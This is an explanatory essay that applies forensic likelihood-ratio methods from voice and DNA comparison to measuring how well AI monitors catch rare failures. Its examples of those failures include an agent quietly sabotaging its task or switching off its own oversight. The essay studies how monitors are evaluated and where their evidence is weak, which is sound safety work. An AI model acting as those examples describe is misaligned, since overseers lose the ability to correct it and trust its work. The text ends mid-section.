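# Monitoring for rare AI failures with few or no examples, and what forensic biometrics shows about it

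## Likelihood ratios, calibration and the shortage of examples

An AI monitor is a system that reads what another AI does, and sometimes its written reasoning or internal activity, and flags suspected misbehaviour for someone to review. Developers run monitors over conversations with the public and over the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients, file systems and web browsers. A safety classifier is a similar system, a model that labels a request or an answer as harmful or harmless. Developers need examples to build these systems and fresh examples to test them. They have plenty for common kinds of misuse, but they may have three real examples, or none, of some of the failures that matter most, such as an agent quietly sabotaging its own task.

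Forensic biometrics has faced a similar shortage of examples for decades. The field compares a trace of a person, such as a voice on a recording, a face in an image or DNA from a stain, with a known individual. An expert has to tell a court how strongly the comparison points to that individual, often with few suitable recordings or profiles to work from. Forensic statisticians have developed a fairly exact vocabulary for stating the strength of evidence and for checking whether the stated strength is right, and most of it applies to monitors.

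A developer may want to know whether its monitor would catch an agent trying to switch off its own oversight, when this has happened only twice, or never. The developer can run the monitor over millions of transcripts (a transcript is the full record of what an AI saw, reasoned and did in one task or conversation) and count the flags, but it can't count the misses because nobody has read the transcripts that raised no flag. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI has acknowledged it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. A testing period with no failures also gives little assurance about later use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models run at such a scale that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the model is in use.

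### Scores, thresholds and four rates

Most monitors first produce a score, a raw number with no fixed meaning. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), one kind of detector is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a number and uses the highest number in a stretch of text as the score. Another kind is a language model that rates harmfulness from 0 to 100, and its scores can't be compared directly with the probe's.

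The developer picks a threshold and flags everything that scores at or above it. Harmless material is easy to get, so a common method is to choose the threshold that flags a fixed share of it, say 1%. Developers can always do this because it requires no examples of real failures. In the same study, a 1% limit on 3,846 harmless traces allowed 38 flags. One detector flagged all 38, but the language model Kimi K3 flagged only 23. Its whole-number scores produced ties, and a threshold must flag either all the traces tied at a score or none of them.

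Four rates describe the monitor and the traffic it checks. Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor catches. The miss rate is the share it fails to catch, which *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for monitors, defines as false negatives divided by all real cases. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the misbehaviour occurs, so it depends on the traffic rather than the monitor. A developer with a great deal of harmless traffic and two real failures can estimate the false alarm rate precisely, but can hardly estimate recall and knows only that the base rate is low.

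### The likelihood ratio and the base rate

The strength of a flag as evidence depends on how much more often it appears in bad transcripts than in harmless ones. The likelihood ratio (LR) measures this strength. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. An LR of 1 means the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

In forensic work, the two hypotheses are usually that the suspect is the source of the trace and that someone else is. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), a study of disputed texts, describes the numerator of the likelihood ratio as similarity and the denominator as typicality. Similarity is how well the trace agrees with the suspect. Typicality is how ordinary the trace is in the relevant population, the group from which the alternative source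 would have come. A close match between two voices is weak evidence if many people in that population sound similar.

Bayes' rule says what to do with the ratio. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. In forensic practice, the expert supplies the LR. Hannig and Iyer (2021) explain in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science* that the prior odds are outside the expert's role. The court sets the prior odds, since it has heard the rest of the case. A developer has no court to do this, so it must choose the prior odds itself. For a transcript about which it knows nothing else, the base rate is the natural choice.

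Suppose that 10 of 10 million transcripts are bad, and that the monitor has a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The LR of a flag is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. The prior odds are about 1 to 1,000,000, so a flag raises the odds to about 990 to 1,000,000, or roughly 1 to 1,010. Counting transcripts gives the same answer. The monitor catches 9.9 of the 10 bad transcripts on average and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 1,000 is real. Most flags are false because bad transcripts are so rare, even though the monitor is accurate.

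The LR would have to reach about a million for a flag to be as likely real as false. At the same recall, that means one false alarm per million harmless transcripts. A second monitor of the same quality, run only on the flagged transcripts, could in principle raise the combined LR to that level, since 990 × 990 is close to a million. But the LRs multiply like this only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If two language models tend to wrongly flag the same unusual transcripts, their combined LR will be lower.

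Published tests of monitors mostly avoid the problem by using far too many bad cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that misbehave because of hostile instructions or other faults. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper also tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of the detector's flags were real, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. These figures imply that a flag has an LR of only about 4. In a test set that is half attacks, the same LR would make 80% of flags real, and the detector would look respectable. The share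 of real flags also varied from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many deliberately confusing harmless cases were included.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting misbehaviour before it happens, does adjust for rarity. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses no more than 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags would be real at a base rate of 8%. It takes the 8% from the rate of malicious user queries, which it describes in a footnote as a proxy. At that base rate, a likelihood ratio of about 27 is enough for 70% of flags to be real. At the one-in-a-million base rate of the earlier example, the same ratio would make about 1 flag in 37,000 real.

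### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well scores separate the two kinds of case. AUROC and recall at a fixed false alarm rate both measure it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out that both measures depend only on how the scores rank the cases. Multiplying every score by ten would therefore change neither.

Likelihood ratios (LRs) or probabilities are calibrated if they agree with what happens. Forensic scientists also use "calibration" for the step that converts a score into an LR. (In the cyber-misuse study above, it means setting a threshold, which produces no LR.) A raw score rarely works as an LR without that conversion. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), no current method for deciding who wrote a text gives well-calibrated LRs without a separate calibration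 model.

Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison*, give a small example of the conversion. The practitioner runs the system on many pairs of recordings from the same speaker and on many pairs from different speakers. Say the same-speaker scores form a bell curve centred on +0.5 and the different-speaker scores one centred on −1.5, both with a variance of 1. A new comparison now scores +0.5. At that point the first curve has a height of 0.399 and the second a height of 0.054, and the LR is one divided by the other, about 7.4. When the two variances are equal, the whole conversion reduces to a straight line:

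natural logarithm of the LR = 1 + 2 × score

The practitioner has to estimate an intercept and a slope from reference data, which are examples whose true answer is known. Morrison and colleagues want those data to match the relevant population and the recording conditions of the case. With only a handful of pairs, the fitted line can easily be too steep, which makes every likelihood ratio too extreme.

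*The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) defines good calibration of a likelihood ratio (LR) as "the LR of the LR is the LR". This means that if the system's stated LR is itself treated as evidence, the LR of that evidence equals the stated value. In a well-calibrated system, a stated LR of 100 is therefore 100 times as common among true cases as among false ones. Hannig and Iyer point out that at most 1 false case in 1,000 can receive an LR of 1,000 or more in such a system. Checking a claim of that size therefore takes thousands of false cases, as well as enough true ones to compare them with.

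A system can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Hannig and Iyer examined a system for matching car paint, built on samples from 36 cars. It separated same-source from different-source pairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982. But when it reported an LR of 12,000, the validation data suggested that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times too high. The correct LR would then be between 0.12 and 12, and a value below 1 would point away from the suspect.

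The usual single measure of both properties is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [ mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over the true cases + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over the false cases ]

Each case receives a penalty, which is only 0.001 for a true case with an LR of 1,000. The penalty is 1.6 for a false case with an LR of 2 and about 10 for a false case with an LR of 1,000, so confident errors get the largest penalties. A system that always answers LR = 1 gives no information about whether a case is true or false. Its penalty is log₂(2), or 1, on every case of either kind, so its Cllr is half of 1 + 1, which is also 1. A system with a Cllr above 1 is therefore worse than one that gives no information. In one example from Morrison and colleagues, a voice system scored 1.068 without a calibration stage and 0.698 with one.

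In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) describe how to split Cllr into the parts due to poor discrimination and poor calibration. They reviewed 136 publications on automated LR systems to establish what a good Cllr value is, but could not because results varied too much with the dataset. They also warn that Cllr is unreliable on small samples. Under the formula, if there are only three true cases and the system gives one of them an LR of 1/1,000, that case alone adds about 1.7 to Cllr, compared with 0.017 if there were 300 true cases.

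Researchers disagree somewhat about how much calibration matters by itself. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, point out that a system which always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless. They would judge systems by overall measures such as Cllr and use calibration measures as a diagnostic during development. For monitors, the importance of calibration probably depends on how the scores are used. If reviewers read the 500 highest-scoring transcripts every day, only the ranking matters. If a developer argues that a week without flags makes sabotage ten times less likely, someone needs to have checked that number, because the whole argument depends on it.

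### What a handful of cases can prove

Suppose the failure has never appeared in n independent trials. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended using 3/n, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the exact formula and shows that a bound below 0.1% requires 2,995 trials without a failure.

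A run of 3,000 transcripts with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million transcripts. To lower the upper bound on the rate to one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million transcripts with no failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. Kaur also calculates an LR for this result. It favours a harm rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by a factor of about 14, which is useful evidence, but it favours 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing tests are adequate for common harms but too small by orders of magnitude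 for rare, catastrophic ones. This seems right, and it is less pessimistic than the usual complaint that such tests are worthless.

The bound also depends on assumptions that real tests tend to violate. It assumes that trials are independent, but test prompts often come in families of near-copies. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 150 independent ones. The trials must also resemble real use, or a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Finally, the number of trials must be fixed in advance, since a tester who stops when the results look good needs a different formula.

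Even when all of that holds, the bound is not the probability that the system is safe. A Bayesian would estimate that probability starting from a prior, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that when no events have been observed, different supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. It also warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can have the opposite effect when used in later calculations. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sample with no harmful outputs gives a lower bound of exactly zero on the probability of harmful output.

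If the developer has k real failures and the monitor catches every one, the standard exact method gives a 95% lower bound on recall of 0.05^(1/k). *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) sets out this method for pass/fail tests in general. The bound is the complement of the previous formula, with misses in place of failures.

| Known failures, all caught | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
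| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| about 300 | 99% |

The 99% recall in the worked example therefore could not be established with so few examples. With only 10 bad transcripts, catching all of them supports a claim of at least 74% recall, and missing one lowers that bound to 61%. The monitor must also have had no part in finding these transcripts. If the developer knows about them because the monitor flagged them, catching all 10 is not evidence of the monitor's recall.

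This uncertainty affects the LR of no flag much more than the LR of a flag. Suppose the false alarm rate is 0.1%, which plentiful harmless traffic can establish, and recall is anywhere from 37% to 100%, as three caught cases allow. The LR of a flag then lies between 370 and 1,000, and a reviewer would treat the flag in much the same way at either end. The LR of no flag is the miss rate divided by 99.9%, so it lies between 0 and 0.63. At 0, the absence of a flag rules out a failure in the transcript, while at 0.63 it is only very weak evidence against one. A developer with three examples can therefore say almost nothing about how much the absence of a flag is worth, even though people cite that absence when they call a system safe.

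### How forensic comparison maps onto monitoring

The two fields line up as follows.

| | Voice comparison | DNA comparison | AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | The suspect is the speaker | The suspect left the trace | The transcript contains the misbehaviour |
| Alternative | Someone else is the speaker | Someone else left the trace | The transcript is harmless |
| Reference data | Same-speaker and different-speaker pairs of recordings | A database of profiles | Known failures and ordinary traffic |
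| Relevant population | Other possible speakers | Other possible sources | Harmless transcripts from the same kind of use |
| Decision-maker | The court | The court | The developer's reviewers and managers |
| What is often missing | Either kind of pair, or both, in matching conditions | Data on how common the profile is among alternative sources | Real failures |

In a simple DNA case, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is easy to estimate, because a laboratory expects a matching profile if the suspect left a clean, unmixed stain. The denominator, the chance that some other person would match, is harder to estimate, especially when the database has never contained the profile. For an AI monitor, the denominator is the easier part. The developer can estimate how often ordinary transcripts get a given score from millions of examples, and the few bad transcripts hidden among them barely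 change the estimate. The numerator is harder because the developer doesn't know how the monitor scores real failures, especially types of failure that nobody has seen.

The comparison is inexact in places. A court usually considers one suspect already implicated by other evidence, while a monitor screens everything, so the prior odds are far lower for a monitor. A monitor also tends to reduce its score to a flag, which treats a transcript just over the threshold the same as one far above it. For a similar reason, Morrison and colleagues regard error rates that depend on a threshold as inconsistent with the LR approach, and prefer to report the LR itself. This is good advice when the LR can be estimated, but estimating it requires reference data for both sides of the ratio. In voice comparison, the expert may have too little of both if the case involves an unusual language or a bad telephone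 line.

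## Voice comparison with a handful of reference speakers

A speaker recogniser is a program that compares two voice recordings and gives a higher score the more the voices resemble each other and differ from other people's. Developers can build one from large general speech databases, but an expert who wants to turn its score into a likelihood ratio (LR) for a court also needs recordings that resemble the ones in the case, and may have only a few. Forensic researchers know fairly precisely how a small sample distorts the LR, but they still disagree about what the expert should tell the court.

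### Why the score needs a second step

A recogniser's score often has the form of a likelihood ratio, but Morrison and Poh explain in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* why nobody can safely read it as one. One common kind of recogniser takes about 28 measurements of the sound at a time and fits 1,024 overlapping bell curves to them, so it has to estimate 85,988 numbers. There is seldom enough speech to estimate them all well. The expert therefore treats the output as a score and uses a simpler second model, such as the pair of bell curves described earlier, to convert it into a likelihood ratio. The second model needs far less data because it has only a few numbers to estimate.

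Matching those data to the case can be hard, however. In an example from Morrison and Poh, the unknown speaker is on a lively mobile phone call, while the suspect gives subdued answers in an echoing interview room with a noisy ventilation system. Each reference pair should contain one recording of each type, and the speakers should share the sex, language and accent of the relevant population. A database of clear studio speech can supply thousands of pairs, but none recorded under these conditions. The expert may have to find or record suitable speakers, and many published studies use just 20 speakers in each dataset.

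### Plug-in and Bayesian likelihood ratios

Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, compared two ways of converting a score when reference data are scarce. Call the new score e, the same-speaker hypothesis H1 and the different-speaker hypothesis H2. Let θ stand for the parameters of the two score curves, which are two means and two variances. If θ were known, the LR would simply be the ratio of the two heights at the new score:

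LR = P(e | θ, H1) / P(e | θ, H2)

In practice θ is unknown, so the plug-in method estimates it from the reference data D and then treats the estimate as the true value. This does little harm with thousands of scores, but with nine, many other values of θ would fit the data almost as well, and some of them would give a very different LR.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over θ and updates it with the reference data, which gives P(θ | D), a weight for every possible value of θ. The court has to choose between H1 and H2 and doesn't care about θ. The expert therefore needs the probability of the score under each hypothesis given only the data, and gets it by averaging over θ:

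P(e | D, H1) = ∫ P(e | θ, H1) × P(θ | D) dθ

In words, the expert takes every possible same-speaker curve, reads off its height at the new score, and weights that height by how plausible the curve is. The same calculation for H2 gives the denominator:

Bayesian LR = P(e | D, H1) / P(e | D, H2)

This is a ratio of two averages. Brümmer and Swart warn against averaging the LR, or its logarithm, over the possible values of θ, because neither average is the number to use in Bayes' rule. Their derivation assumes that the same θ produced both the reference scores and the score in the case. That assumption fails if the reference and case recordings were made under different conditions.

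For bell curves, the integral has an exact solution. With n reference scores, mean m, sample standard deviation s and a standard non-informative prior, the averaged curve is a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on m, with its width set by s × √(1 + 1/n). It looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, especially when n is small.

### A worked example

Say the expert has 3 true (same-speaker) scores with a mean of 2 and 27 false (different-speaker) scores with a mean of −2. Both sets have a sample standard deviation of 1. The new score is 4, which is 2 standard deviations above the true mean and 6 above the false mean.

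| | Height of true curve at 4 | Height of false curve at 4 | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (bell curves) | 0.054 | 0.0000000061 | 8.9 million |
| Bayesian (Student-t curves) | 0.077 | 0.0000041 | 19,000 |

The plug-in likelihood ratio (LR) is e¹⁶, since the exponent is half the difference between 6² and 2². The Bayesian LR uses a true curve with 2 degrees of freedom and a width of 1.155, and a false curve with 26 degrees of freedom and a width of 1.018. The Bayesian LR is smaller than the plug-in LR by a factor of almost 500.

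Nearly all of that drop comes from the false curve, even though it is based on nine times as many scores as the true curve. The new score is far beyond the range expected of 27 false scores, so the false curve's height there depends on extrapolation. Those 27 scores are compatible, at the 95% level, with an underlying standard deviation as high as 1.37. If it were 1.3 instead of 1, the plug-in LR would fall from 8.9 million to about 7,400. The Bayesian average includes these wider curves, which contribute most of the height that far out. With 30 true and 405 false scores and the same means and standard deviations, the Bayesian LR would be about 4.6 million, roughly half the plug-in figure.

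Even an LR of 19,000 may be far too high, because 27 pairs from a few speakers are not 27 independent observations. For this reason, Morrison and Poh count speakers instead of pairs. If the 27 false scores came from three speakers and counted as three observations, the same formula would give an LR of about 14.

For an AI developer, examples of real failures are the scarce ones. Suppose the scores above came from a monitor and a new transcript scored −2, the average for harmless transcripts. The plug-in LR for misbehaviour would be about 1/3,000, which looks like strong reassurance. The Bayesian LR, with the harmless curve known exactly and the failure curve estimated from three cases, would be about 1/24. A low score or the absence of a flag is therefore weak reassurance when the developer has only three failures to compare against.

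### The test with 3 and 10 speakers

Brümmer and Swart tested both methods on scores from a speaker recogniser entered in a 2012 evaluation run by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. With three recordings per speaker, three speakers gave 9 same-speaker and 27 different-speaker scores, and ten speakers gave 30 and 405. For each number of speakers, they repeated the test with 1,000 random selections of speakers and averaged the error rates. They counted an error whenever the LR, combined with a given prior, led to the wrong decision, and they varied the prior over a wide range.

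With three speakers, the Bayesian method led to clearly better decisions. The plug-in LRs were overconfident, while the Bayesian LRs became more moderate as the data shrank. The gap narrowed with ten speakers. The reference scores came from older recordings than the test scores, and the score distributions had shifted slightly between the two. Neither method could correct for this shift. Averaging over θ accounts for the uncertainty from having few recordings, but the average is still centred in the wrong place if those recordings don't match the test conditions.

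### Pulling the likelihood ratio towards 1

The Bayesian method is one of several that shrink the LR, moving it towards the neutral value of 1 when data are scarce. Morrison and Poh compared it with two others.

Ordinary logistic regression fits a straight line from the score to the logarithm of the LR. When the same-speaker and different-speaker reference scores don't overlap, as often happens in small samples, the best-fitting line is infinitely steep. To prevent this, Morrison and Poh use regularised logistic regression, which adds two invented data points at every real score, one labelled same-speaker and one different-speaker. These points flatten the line. Their combined weight is fixed, at five data points in this study, so they have much more effect with ten real scores than with thousands.

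Empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB) leave moderate LRs alone and limit extreme ones. To find the limits, the expert supposes that the reference results contained one more misleading LR of a given size. If that one error would make the system less useful for decisions than always reporting an LR of 1, the value is too extreme to report. As a rule of thumb, the LR can't exceed the number of different-speaker scores or fall below one divided by the number of same-speaker scores. The 27 different-speaker scores in the worked example would then support an LR of at most about 27.

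A real case shows how much the choice matters. The voice on a mobile phone recording belonged to one of two sisters, and both cooperated by making five recordings on the same phone. Morrison and Poh calculated the LR for the elder sister over the younger:

| Method | LR |
|---|---|
| Plug-in bell curves | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Bayesian | 1/2,439 |
| ELUB | 1/5 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 1/4.6 |

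All four methods favour the younger sister. The plug-in figure favours her by more than a billion billion to one, which ten recordings can't justify. If the odds were even beforehand, the Bayesian LR of 2,439 would give a 99.96% probability that she was the speaker, and the ELUB LR of 5 would give 83%. When the researchers held out each of the ten known recordings in turn, every method favoured the correct sister every time. Ten correct answers out of ten is a good record, but it can't show whether the LR should be 5 or 2,439.

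Morrison and Poh also ran simulations in which they knew the correct LR. They drew 10 true and 10 false scores from bell curves, fitted each method, and repeated this 1,000 times. The plug-in LRs scattered widely on both sides of the correct values. The Bayesian LRs were usually closer to 1, but a substantial share still overstated the evidence, which LRs from regularised logistic regression hardly ever did. The methods were also compared on Cllr, an error measure that penalises confident mistakes. The Bayesian method had the best Cllr, or close to it, in every simulation, and ELUB usually had the worst.

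Those simulations suited the Bayesian method because the simulated scores followed the bell curves of equal width that it assumed. Real scores often don't follow such curves. On scores from one real voice system, ordinary logistic regression had a Cllr of 0.261, the regularised version 0.290 and the Bayesian method 0.374. Morrison and Poh prefer regularised logistic regression overall, because its LRs are easier to defend when data are scarce and it doesn't depend on the shape of the curves. They concede that the weight of five was arbitrary and perhaps too strong. They did not rerun the study with a smaller weight, because they advise experts to fix the weight before seeing results.

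Shrinkage, often described as the cautious choice, protects a suspect only when the evidence implicates them, as when it moves an LR from 2,000 to 5. When it moves an LR from 1/2,000 to 1/5, it weakens evidence that might have cleared the suspect.

### Accuracy and stability with 20 to 100 speakers

In *System performance as a function of calibration methods* (2021), Wang and Hughes tested the same remedies on scores with skewed distributions, which they based on measurements of English speakers saying "um". They simulated 20 to 100 speakers, in steps of ten, for both the calibration and test data, and repeated the simulation 100 times at each size.

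Their abstract gives ELUB a "mean" of 0.66 and a "range" of 0.21–0.59. The mean is the average Cllr over the 100 replications. The range is the highest Cllr minus the lowest across those replications, and it varied from 0.21 to 0.59 depending on the number of speakers. The mean therefore need not fall between those two figures.

| Method | Mean Cllr | Highest minus lowest Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.37–0.38 | 0.27 with 20 speakers, 0.06 with 100 |
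| Regularised logistic regression | 0.54 with 20 speakers, 0.41 with 100 | about 0.1 or less |
| Bayesian | 0.54–0.56 | about 0.1 or less |
| ELUB | 0.65–0.66 | 0.59 with 20 speakers, 0.21 at its smallest |

ELUB was therefore the least accurate and least stable method. The paper also says that some ELUB results exceeded 1 even with 100 speakers, but its own figures rule this out. Those results had a mean of about 0.65 and a range of about 0.27, so none could have been above 0.93.

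Choosing among the other three methods means weighing average accuracy against stability. Ordinary logistic regression was the most accurate on average, but with 20 speakers its performance depended heavily on which speakers were in the sample. Wang and Hughes would give priority to reducing that uncertainty, and recommend ordinary logistic regression only above about 40 speakers. Their own results don't seem to support so strong a preference. With 20 speakers, the worst Cllr from ordinary logistic regression can't have been above about 0.65, while the regularised version averaged 0.54. An expert who followed their recommendation would accept a worse result in most samples to avoid a slightly worse one in a few. Stability is also not enough on its own, since a system that always gives LR = 1 is perfectly stable but provides no evidence either way.

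The case for stability is stronger with newer recognisers. Wang and Hughes (2024), in *Balancing validity and reliability as a function of sampling variability*, simulated scores from three generations of the technology and calibrated them with logistic regression. With 20 speakers, mean Cllr improved from 0.46 for the oldest system to 0.31 for the middle one and 0.24 for the newest. But the gap between the best and worst replications was 0.70 for the oldest, 1.29 for the middle one and 1.01 for the newest. Unlike the oldest system, both newer ones sometimes had a Cllr above 1, which is worse than giving no information. This is probably because a better recogniser separates same-speaker from different-speaker scores more completely, so a small sample contains little information about the slope of the calibration line.

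Bayesian calibration reduced the middle system's gap from 1.29 to 0.32, but the newest system's only from 1.01 to 0.99. With 40 or more speakers, it made the newest system less stable than logistic regression did. No single remedy worked for every recogniser, so an expert can't choose one from the sample size alone.

### One number or a range

All these methods produce a single LR. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Lund and Iyer, both statisticians at NIST, argue that a single LR hides too much. They want experts to state which models they would accept as plausible and report the range of LRs those models produce. They arrange the assumptions in a "lattice", from weak to strict, and report a range for each level. The ranges narrow as the assumptions get stricter, so a reader can see how much of the answer comes from the assumptions and how much from the data.

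One example uses simulated fingerprints, with 10,000 same-finger comparisons and 100,000 different-finger comparisons. The highest different-finger score was 36. For a new score of 37, the plausible models gave likelihood ratios from a finite lower limit up to infinity, because even 100,000 different-finger comparisons could not rule out a model in which different fingers never score 37.

Brümmer and Swart had already argued against reporting a spread of LRs. They imagine an expert who simulates many small databases, calculates a plug-in LR from each, and tells the court the average logarithm of the LR, plus or minus a standard deviation. The court needs one number to update its odds, but the expert has given it two and no rule for combining them. If the court uses the average alone, it will generally be wrong, because the average omits a term that the correct Bayesian LR contains. In their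 view, the calculation of the LR should already include uncertainty about θ, which moderates the result.

The argument is sound for uncertainty about θ, but Lund and Iyer are mainly concerned that the scores may not follow a bell curve or that the expert may have chosen a poor prior. Bayesian averaging over every bell curve that fits the data doesn't account for either possibility. An expert could also average over several types of model, but would have to decide how much weight to give each, and another expert might decide differently.

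In the worked example, the choice of prior hardly matters. The standard prior gave an LR of 19,000, and the nearly flat prior that Brümmer and Swart used would give about 23,000. But counting speakers instead of pairs reduced the LR from 19,000 to about 14. If the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, an LR of 19,000 would make it 95% probable that the suspect was the speaker, and an LR of 14 would make it 1.4% probable. A court that heard only one of these two LRs would not know that the other was also defensible.

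Lund and Iyer also object to a court multiplying its own prior odds by an expert's LR. Bayes' rule describes how a person should update their own beliefs, and they find no basis in it for a juror to adopt someone else's LR. A NIST news item about the paper gives the example of two experts who both reason correctly but report LRs of 50 and 500. An editor's note adds that NIST as an institution is not making a policy recommendation.

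In *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) call the paper's objection a straw man, since nobody had recommended that jurors adopt an expert's LR without question. Courts can accept, reject or modify it after cross-examination. Gittelson and colleagues also deny that an LR has a "true value" from which it could deviate, because it describes a state of knowledge. They agree that experts should test how sensitive an LR is to their assumptions, and say that courts already explore this.

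Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, answered with a list of published passages that do seem to recommend the practice. According to one, a scientist might tell the court that the findings "multiply those odds by one thousand". Their argument is stronger on this point, at least judging by the published wording. They also go further than before, arguing that no expert has the expertise to choose one model from a pool of plausible ones. In their view, experts should report the range of reasonable results and how the method performed on known cases, and the court should treat the expert's LR as just another score.

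The two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests, since both want the assumptions examined. They still disagree about whether a single LR is the best summary of the evidence. A decision needs one number, and a properly averaged LR is a better candidate than a plug-in one. The range shows whether the data can support a decision at all, so a developer deciding whether to rely on a monitor needs both the averaged LR and the range.

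### When reference recordings are similar enough

All of this assumes that the reference recordings suit the case. Morrison (2021), in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics*, describes a case where they did not. The speakers had West Yorkshire accents, and the police had recorded the disputed speech covertly in a car, with engine and traffic noise, but the calibration data were high-quality recordings of people with standard southern English accents. There was only one recording of each person, so the same-speaker pairs came from different parts of the same recording. Such pairs probably match far better than two recordings made on different days, which would make the same-speaker scores too high.

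A validation test might not expose a mistake like this. Experts usually split one collection of recordings into calibration data and test data. If the collection is unsuitable, both sets share the flaw, so the system can perform well on the test but still give misleading LRs in the case. Morrison concludes that the expert has to judge whether the data are suitable before any testing, and should describe them openly so that another expert can challenge that judgement. The same problem arises when a developer calibrates a monitor on staged failures and tests it on more staged failures.

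Nobody has set a clear standard for that judgement. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, published in 2026, describes the same difficulty in comparing texts. People write differently in different settings, so the calibration texts should resemble the disputed one. But the field has not defined how similar they must be or which features matter most, so the expert decides. If the disputed text is a threat, comparable texts are rare, and also requiring the right dialect may leave too few to use. The expert must also decide how to build the different-author pairs. Pairing other authors' writing with the disputed text gives systematically different LRs from pairing it with the suspect's known writing, and there is little evidence about which is better.

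The paper proposes methods that need no calibration data. The best one, the Hapax Correction, adjusts a text-comparison score using a measure of how much unusual material a text contains for its size. Across 15 collections of texts, from academic papers to chat logs, it beat logistic regression calibration in about 45% of tests. When it lost, it was within 5% of logistic regression more than half the time. This is useful for an expert who has no suitable calibration texts, but the expert would still need suitable texts to check that the method works in the case, and would again have to decide which texts are similar enough to the case.

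## A DNA profile that the database has never seen

An expert comparing voices may have only a few recordings, while an expert comparing DNA may have thousands of reference profiles but no example of the one that matters. Suppose a suspect's Y-chromosome profile matches male DNA from a crime scene. If the suspect left the DNA, the profiles would be certain to match, barring laboratory errors. If another man left it, the probability of a match is the share of men in the relevant population who have that profile. The likelihood ratio (LR) is therefore one divided by that share. If the expert searches a database of 10,000 men and doesn't find the profile, the observed share is zero and the LR is infinite.

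An infinite LR would mean that the suspect is certainly the source, whatever the other evidence, and a sample of 10,000 men can't justify that certainty. Forensic statisticians call this the rare type match problem. Charles Brenner, who proposed one of the solutions below, called it the fundamental problem of forensic mathematics.

### Why Y-chromosome profiles are so often new

Laboratories use the Y chromosome mainly when a sample contains far more female than male DNA, as often happens after a sexual assault. An ordinary profile would then show little except the victim's DNA. To make a Y profile, the laboratory examines a set of markers, which are places on the chromosome where a short DNA sequence repeats, and lists the number of repeats at each one.

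Each generation reshuffles the markers in ordinary DNA, so an expert can estimate how common each marker value is and multiply the results to get the frequency of a combination, even one that nobody has recorded. But a father passes his Y chromosome to his son as a single block, changed only by an occasional mutation. Its markers are therefore not independent, so the expert cannot multiply their frequencies and needs the frequency of the whole list of marker values. If each of 27 markers could take only five values, there would be about 7 billion billion possible lists, and most of those that men carry would be missing from any database.

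Better laboratory kits have made the problem worse because they distinguish more men, so more profiles appear in a database once or not at all. A son's profile differs from his father's 2.5% of the time with a 12-marker kit and 13.5% of the time with a 27-marker kit (Andersen and Balding, 2021, *Assessing the Forensic Value of DNA Evidence from Y Chromosomes and Mitogenomes*).

### The chance that the next profile is new

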